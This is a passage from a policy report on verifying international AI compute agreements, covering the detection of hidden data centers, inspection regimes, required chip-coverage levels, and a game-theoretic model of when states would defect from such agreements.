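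The work of checking candidates grows quickly as the size limit falls. By these counts, 20 teams each visiting one site a week would need up to 66 weeks to see every data center above 10 megawatts, but between 10 and 29 years to see every one above 0.1 megawatt. Those estimates cover only sites already known to be data centers. A flat load of 10 megawatts could also be a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, and millions of American businesses are in the size range of a 0.1-megawatt site.

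Foreign governments would also need the electricity records, which belong to the local utility. A suspected government could withhold or alter them. Foreign governments can use satellites without anyone's permission, so Koopmanschap and Barten would screen first with satellites and then check the results against electricity data.

#### Heat, aircraft and ground sensors

Scher and Thiergart point out that infrared images may help because a working data center stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. Wasil and colleagues call infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites. But visible and infrared images are better at finding data centers than at identifying what the computers inside are doing. Scher and Thiergart think satellites probably can't tell an AI data center from an ordinary one.

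Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a state can refuse to let them fly over its territory. Sensors that pick up vibration or sound can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useless for searching a whole country. Intercepting a site's internet traffic would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

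#### Megawatts and chips

Satellites detect data centers by their cooling equipment, so whether they can spot a site depends on how much power it uses. At the same power, a site with more efficient chips can hold more H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Horinger, which uses Ascend chips, needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while the equipment at OpenAI's Abilene site, which uses newer Nvidia chips, needs about 0.8. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold around 4,800 H100e of Ascend chips or 12,000 H100e of the newer Nvidia ones.

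A stock of older or Chinese chips is easier to find than a stock of the latest American ones because it uses more electricity for the same computing power. If performance per watt keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could hold about four times as much computing power as one built today. That would not help a state whose hidden chips all predate the agreement, because their efficiency stays the same.

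#### Sites that a state tries to hide

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated and the range very uncertain. No published experiment has tested how well outsiders can find a large AI data center that its owner is hiding.

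They also argue that several independent methods together are more likely to find a site than one alone. If satellites had a 60% chance of finding a site and electricity records independently had a 50% chance, using both would give an 80% chance. But the same government would be trying to defeat both methods, so a site that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. The combined chance would therefore be between 60% and 80%.

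### Putting the two limits together

Chip accounting and searches for hidden sites work better together than either does alone. Suppose accounting shows that at most a million H100e are missing, and a search would reliably find any site with more than 10,000. A state would need at least 100 sites to hide the whole million. If each site had an independent 5% chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance that all 100 stayed secret for the year would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

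In practice, discoveries would not be independent, since one site could lead investigators to the rest through shared suppliers and staff. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. It concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a training run spread across several sites.

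If a single site of 10,000 H100e had the same 5% chance of being discovered within a year, it would very likely stay secret long enough to repeat GPT-4's training run, which would take it 90 days. The accounting doesn't help much either, because the site would hold only 1% of the million H100e that might be missing. Together, these methods could give good evidence that no state has a huge hidden stock, but they would leave real doubt about one or two sites near the detection limit.

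### Insiders and purchase records

Many people know about a secret data center, including builders, electricians, operators and the researchers who use it. Suppose each of 200 insiders has a 0.2% chance per year of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is 33% in the first year and 70% over three years. With 50 insiders, it falls to about 10% in the first year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Koopmanschap and Barten expect human sources, as well as satellites, to be less useful for small sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention.

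Five of the eight proposals compared include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Whistleblowers most need protection in states that would punish them severely, but other countries can protect only those who manage to leave. Interviews can still help if inspectors ask many employees the same questions separately and compare the answers with travel and employment records. Two proposals also include tracking where AI researchers work, since a leading engineer who disappears from public work may have joined a secret project.

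The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include none of the detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. They would control declared or tracked sites and chips but have no separate way to find the rest.

Purchase records can expose a site before it starts operating. A data center needs transformers, chillers, generators and network equipment as well as chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to look for buyers that haven't declared a site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also recommends monitoring purchases of data-center equipment. Much of that equipment has other uses, so a purchase usually justifies only a closer look.

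Chip smuggling cases show that a large purchase can attract attention without stopping the buyer. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order of Nvidia chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled. In the Supermicro case, the US government put shipments to the front company on hold long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

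Intelligence agencies can combine all of these leads with intercepted messages and secret sources, which is one reason the published limits may be too pessimistic. Nobody outside the agencies knows how small a site they could find, so a government without a strong intelligence service would have to trust another country's claims.

### The enrichment plant at Fordow

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is a useful case because Iran built it while inspectors were already working at its declared nuclear sites. The plant is inside a mountain near Qom. Satellite images that the IAEA later examined showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American, British and French intelligence agencies discovered the site and watched it in secret. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and the leaders of the three countries made it public four days later. Inspectors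 visited in late October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of them yet in operation.

About three years passed between the renewed construction and the public disclosure, or up to seven if the earlier work counts. The intelligence agencies knew about the site sooner, but the IAEA could not inspect it because nobody had told the IAEA it existed. The images became strong evidence only after someone knew which mountain to examine.

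Fordow was discovered in time because enrichment plants are slow to build and start up. Data centers can be built and started much faster. The very large sites that Epoch AI has tracked take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, and a 10-megawatt site is a hundredth of that size. A state that put 10,000 chips into an existing building could finish several 90-day training runs before an investigation as long as the one at Fordow became public. Speed of detection therefore matters more for data centers than it did for Fordow, but there is less evidence about how quickly a site can be detected than about how large it must be to be detected.

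### Inspecting a suspicious site

Satellite images, electricity records and informants can raise suspicions about a building, but someone then has to go inside to check. In a challenge inspection, one party demands a visit at short notice to a site that another party has not declared. Six of the eight proposals include such inspections. Even a brief visit could settle whether a site is a data center, because inspectors can easily tell racks of AI accelerators from, for example, the machinery of a paper mill.

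The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it must give them some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal how it learned about the site. Parties to an AI agreement might use inspections more often if they were routine, for example if each side could request a fixed number per year without giving a reason.

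Governments have found it hard to agree on such a number. During talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from technical analysis. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections.

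A fixed number of inspections is more likely to find a hidden data center when the leads are better. If a search produced 100 equally suspicious buildings and one was a hidden data center, seven inspections a year would have a 7% chance of finding it in the first year. If informants and purchase records narrowed the list to ten buildings, the same seven inspections would have a 70% chance.

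## Does coverage have to be nearly complete?

Even with good leads and regular inspections, a state might keep some chips that nobody finds. Whether that would ruin an agreement depends on what the agreement forbids and how one measures the missing chips.

### Three measures of the gap

One can measure the uncovered chips as a share of the world's computing power, as an absolute amount, or against the computing power that rivals may use for the same work. These measures can give opposite answers about whether coverage has to be nearly complete.

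Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and one state hides 2% of it, or 400,000 H100e. If the agreement is meant to keep two blocs equal in total computing power, this hardly matters, because each bloc would declare 9.8 million H100e and the cheating bloc would have 51% of the true total. Aarne and Petrie list a cap on total data-center capacity among the ways to preserve a balance of power, and the hidden share is the right measure for such a cap.

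If the agreement bans large training runs, the absolute amount of hidden computing power matters more. The hidden chips could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about 73 days, which would break every training ban in the proposals compared earlier.

The advantage that the hidden 2% gives the state depends on how much computation others may use. If rivals can train on 5 million H100e, the hidden stock is harmless, because it does 8% as much computation in the same time. It could be decisive under the draft by Scher and colleagues, where nobody else may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a run and the hidden stock could do about 1,200 times that in 90 days.

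Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share. Negotiators who accept this can still work out the coverage they need. If they can tolerate A uncovered H100e in a world with W, the required coverage is

1 − A/W

If W is 20 million H100e, keeping uncovered compute to 320,000 H100e requires 98.4% coverage. If W grows to 50 million, the requirement rises to 99.4%. A treaty that required only 98.4% would then allow 800,000 uncovered H100e, so writing the limit in H100e would be safer than writing it as a percentage.

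### The argument for near-total coverage

The argument that coverage must be nearly complete has four premises:

1. The uncovered chips are enough to produce the forbidden capability.
2. A state can hide them for as long as the work takes.
3. The state would gain by using them.
4. Other states could not respond in time.

If all four conditions hold, the agreement fails. The most direct way to prevent this is to leave too few uncovered chips to meet the first condition.

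The best objection to the first premise is that no single project would hold all the uncovered chips, since many would belong to small companies and buyers of smuggled hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most chips and already keep records for export controls. They think it could leave so few chips unaccounted for that the remainder would be comparable to marginal sources such as gaming cards.

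Gaps in coverage matter less when they come from stray chips than when a government plans to cheat, because the government can collect scattered chips or use them where they are. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across several sites loses little efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly. They conclude that monitors must be able to check small data centers as well as large ones. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could hardly prove that no secret government data center exists.

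The strongest point against the second premise is that secret projects need people. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would sign such an agreement only if fear of advanced AI were widespread, in which case some people inside a secret project would probably share that fear and report the project. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These three need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they would be. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

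Some violations would also be over before anyone reported them. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three days. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so their verification layers offer less assurance against such a short run. To prevent one, other states would have to find the site while its owner was still equipping it.

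A state might admit that chips are missing and claim that it lost them. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". The excuse is believable only if chips often go missing for innocent reasons, so better record-keeping everywhere would weaken it. They also suggest refusing to renew the missing chips' operating licenses, which would disable covered chips but not older ones, which don't need a license.

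A secret model is hard to profit from, which is one reason to doubt the third premise. Aarne and Petrie point out that nobody could publish such a model without revealing the forbidden training run, and that companies are unlikely to spend enormous sums on something they cannot sell. But a government could use the model privately for cyber operations, military planning or further AI research. It might also start a project in case a rival had one. Scher and colleagues expect that if states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some.

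The fourth premise looks weak at first because the other states would have far more chips. In the example, they could put 49 times as much computing power into the same work after discovering the violation. Aarne and Petrie also think it is currently implausible that a cheating state could do something decisive within hours of breaking the rules.

However, this response restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent, and it comes too late if the hidden model is already finished. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and do not say what response would deter a violation. Scher and colleagues discuss a related criticism of their own draft, that leaving any AI chips in existence lets a state break out too quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, which would give others time to intervene. Their draft would still keep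 the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and would rely on strong verification and the political will to act on it.

A large gap in coverage is therefore tolerable if one of the other premises is reliably false. To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a state would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips, which makes the second premise doubtful. A few hundred hidden chips would be enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that agreement would depend mostly on the state's motives and on fast retaliation.

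### When cheating pays

The stability model mentioned at the start of this report puts these motives and responses into one inequality. Aarne and Petrie consider two states in an agreement, each deciding whether to keep its promises or defect in secret. They define four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation. They set it to 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe, compared with cooperation.
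- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the defector builds a lead.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A defector therefore gets something only if there is no catastrophe and it wins. Cooperation holds if the expected value of defecting is less than 1:

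U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying U(W) by 1 − P(doom) gives 1.35, so P(W|D) must be below 1/1.35, or about 0.74, to deter defection. A state would therefore defect only if it believed it had nearly a three-in-four chance of winning.

The inputs are rough. The 0.1 is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie double that 5% because the respondents allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, and probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. The 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that cares mainly about keeping what it has would put U(W) near 1, while one that values territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10.

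#### When detection makes no difference

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, defection does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. To find that point, set P(W|D) to its maximum of 1. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie write this threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The two thresholds are equal only when U(W) is 2.

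| U(W) | Limit on the defector's chance of winning, if P(doom) is 0.1 | P(doom) above which cooperation always holds | Threshold as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The error is dangerous when U(W) is large. If U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 0.3, the printed version implies that cooperation is safe, but a state with an even chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from defecting. The error does not affect the limit of 0.74, which comes from the correct inequality.

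If a government values winning enough, no verification can make defecting a bad choice. Even when the other side detects a defection immediately, the defector still has about a 0.5 chance of winning, so defecting is the better choice whenever U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is more than 2. With P(doom) at 0.1, the threshold for U(W) is about 2.2. Finding more chips can change the decision only if the product is between 1 and 2. Most of the 2 to 10 range for U(W) is above the threshold, and for a government with a value that high, even perfect coverage would not make the agreement stable.

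#### Where hidden chips enter

Hidden chips affect the decision through P(W|D). Suppose a secret project has a probability h of staying hidden long enough to build its lead, and that its owner then wins with probability w. If others find it early, its owner has an even chance. Then

P(W|D) = h × w + (1 − h) × 0.5

If w is 0.9, P(W|D) stays below 0.74 as long as h is below about 0.6, so the other side needs only a 40% chance of finding the project in time. If U(W) is 2 instead of 1.5, the other side needs an 86% chance.

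Searching for hidden sites lowers h, while better coverage leaves the project with fewer chips and so lowers w. If the hidden stock is small enough that w is 0.7, cooperation holds in the main example even if nobody ever finds the chips. This supports tolerating a small gap in coverage when rivals keep advancing. Under a freeze, however, the same stock could give its owner a much higher w.

#### What the model leaves out

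Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing a race to another state is probably better than a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68, because a state loses less if its defection fails.

They also consider only two players, but each government would have to worry about several others. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted development without enforcing the halt globally, the next closest country would catch up, likely within a couple of years. The inequality does not cover this case, in which a third state can win even if neither of the first two cheats.

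For hidden chips, the most important assumption is that a violation draws an immediate response. Intelligence about a secret site is often ambiguous, and a government may spend months seeking an inspection before it abandons the agreement. It may also decide that a few hundred chips are not worth a new race. The cheating state can then expect to get away with a small violation, which is most useful when the limits are strictest.

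A secret project may also carry a lower risk of catastrophe than an open race because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a defector who was almost sure to win could give up some of its lead to work more carefully. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.4 in a race, cooperation would hold whatever the defector's chance of winning. But if a hidden project with no competition could cut the risk to 0.1, the limit of 0.74 on that chance would apply again.

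One side may also start ahead. A state that already has an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 in the main example, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

### What different agreements need

The table gives estimates of how much uncovered computing power one state could hold before it could defeat each kind of agreement. The estimates assume 90-day runs, a world total of 20 million H100e and algorithms that become six times more efficient each year.

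| Type of agreement | Tolerable uncovered stock (H100e) | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Under 320,000 | 98.4% |
| Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Under 320 | 99.998% |
| Fixed capability ceiling that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today | 320,000 now, 1,500 in three years | 98.4% now, 99.99% in three years |
| Safety rules for declared developers | No fixed limit | Only the developers' own data centers |
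| Limits on how people use a model | A few chips | Not achievable through chips alone |

These figures for the training limits are optimistic because they assume a 90-day training run. A state willing to train for a year would need only about a quarter as many chips.

A ban on the largest training runs is the easiest training limit to uphold, especially if the limit rises as the leaders advance, because a larger stock of uncovered chips is then tolerable.

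A capability ceiling would require the parties to keep lowering their limits as algorithms improve. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body tighten limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency, unless the United States or China vetoes the change. Monitors would also see the code of every approved run above 10²² FLOP. Unfamiliar methods in that code could be early evidence of forbidden research, though a secret project would presumably hide its methods from inspectors.

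Safety rules for declared developers need much less coverage. Aarne and Petrie describe fitting FlexHEG only to the data centers that train the most powerful models. Outsiders could then check that every public model corresponds to a verified training run. If such devices were scarce, developers could reserve them for safety tests on finished models. This could build confidence among companies that want to cooperate, but it would reveal little about a secret project. Aarne and Petrie add that enforcement has limited value here, because a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to uncovered chips.

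Limits on how AI is used are the hardest to enforce by controlling chips. Six H100s are enough to run a large model, and Aarne and Petrie observe that a chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to fix them or to exploit them. Controlling the model is more workable. Covered chips could block the transfer of a model's weights to unapproved devices, which would keep the model inside a group of trusted machines. Every chip in that group would have to be covered, regardless of how many uncovered chips exist elsewhere. This approach does not help with models whose weights are already public.

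Some agreements hardly depend on coverage. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, but that it would take several years of serious work before they could verify rules on data-center computations.

#### Three views of the remaining gap

Aarne and Petrie accept that some chips will stay outside any agreement. They still expect the most powerful models to be under control, and they consider those models the largest threat to international security.

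Scher and colleagues want nearly every cluster above 16 H100s to be in a monitored building. They also want limits on research, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. They warn that their agreement would fail if a new kind of AI needed far less computation.

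According to Aarne and Petrie, skeptics of compute-based control object that as efficiency rises, smaller and smaller clusters will be able to achieve any given capability. If this continued far enough, covering every AI accelerator would not help, because gaming cards would be enough. Aarne and Petrie reply that the owners of large clusters would still be ahead. But in an appendix on updating the rules, they concede that computations below an initial limit could eventually become dangerous, and that older chips without FlexHEG make this problem unavoidable.

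The disagreement is largely about what an agreement is for. If states only want to govern the most advanced current models, a coverage gap of 1% or 2% is probably tolerable, as long as the leaders keep advancing and use their lead to build defenses. If states want to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands for decades, the skeptics' objection is strong, and they would need both near-total coverage and limits on research.

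### What "self-enforcing" can still mean

In game theory, an agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, with no outside authority to compel them. Applied to hardware, the term suggests something stronger, namely that the chips themselves block forbidden work and nobody has to monitor their owners.

According to Aarne and Petrie, a registry of chips would be unnecessary only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof and the mechanism blocked every violation, so that nobody needed the threat of punishment. Chips that lack the mechanism would also have to be of no concern. They think this might happen eventually, but consider it very unlikely when states first come to rely on the technology.

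Until then, the mechanism can enforce the agreement only on covered chips. A smuggled chip that carries it still blocks forbidden work wherever the chip ends up. For uncovered chips, states would need the usual tools of arms control, such as inspections and sanctions. The hardware makes this easier by leaving inspectors fewer chips to monitor, but governments still have to supply the threat of retaliation.

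Strong enforcement on covered chips can make chips outside the agreement more valuable. If a hidden project is discovered, the states that followed the rules may need time to remove the restrictions from their own chips, and the cheating state can use that time to extend its lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules.

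Required updates could also make a small hidden stockpile more dangerous. Suppose chips shut down unless every major power signs new firmware every three months. A state with 400,000 hidden H100e, 2% of the world's computing power, could refuse to sign, and within three months its hidden chips would be nearly all that still worked. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the powers extend the old firmware without the others. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old firmware on its own chips. If an extension required two of three signatures, any two powers could still shut down the third's chips by withholding theirs.
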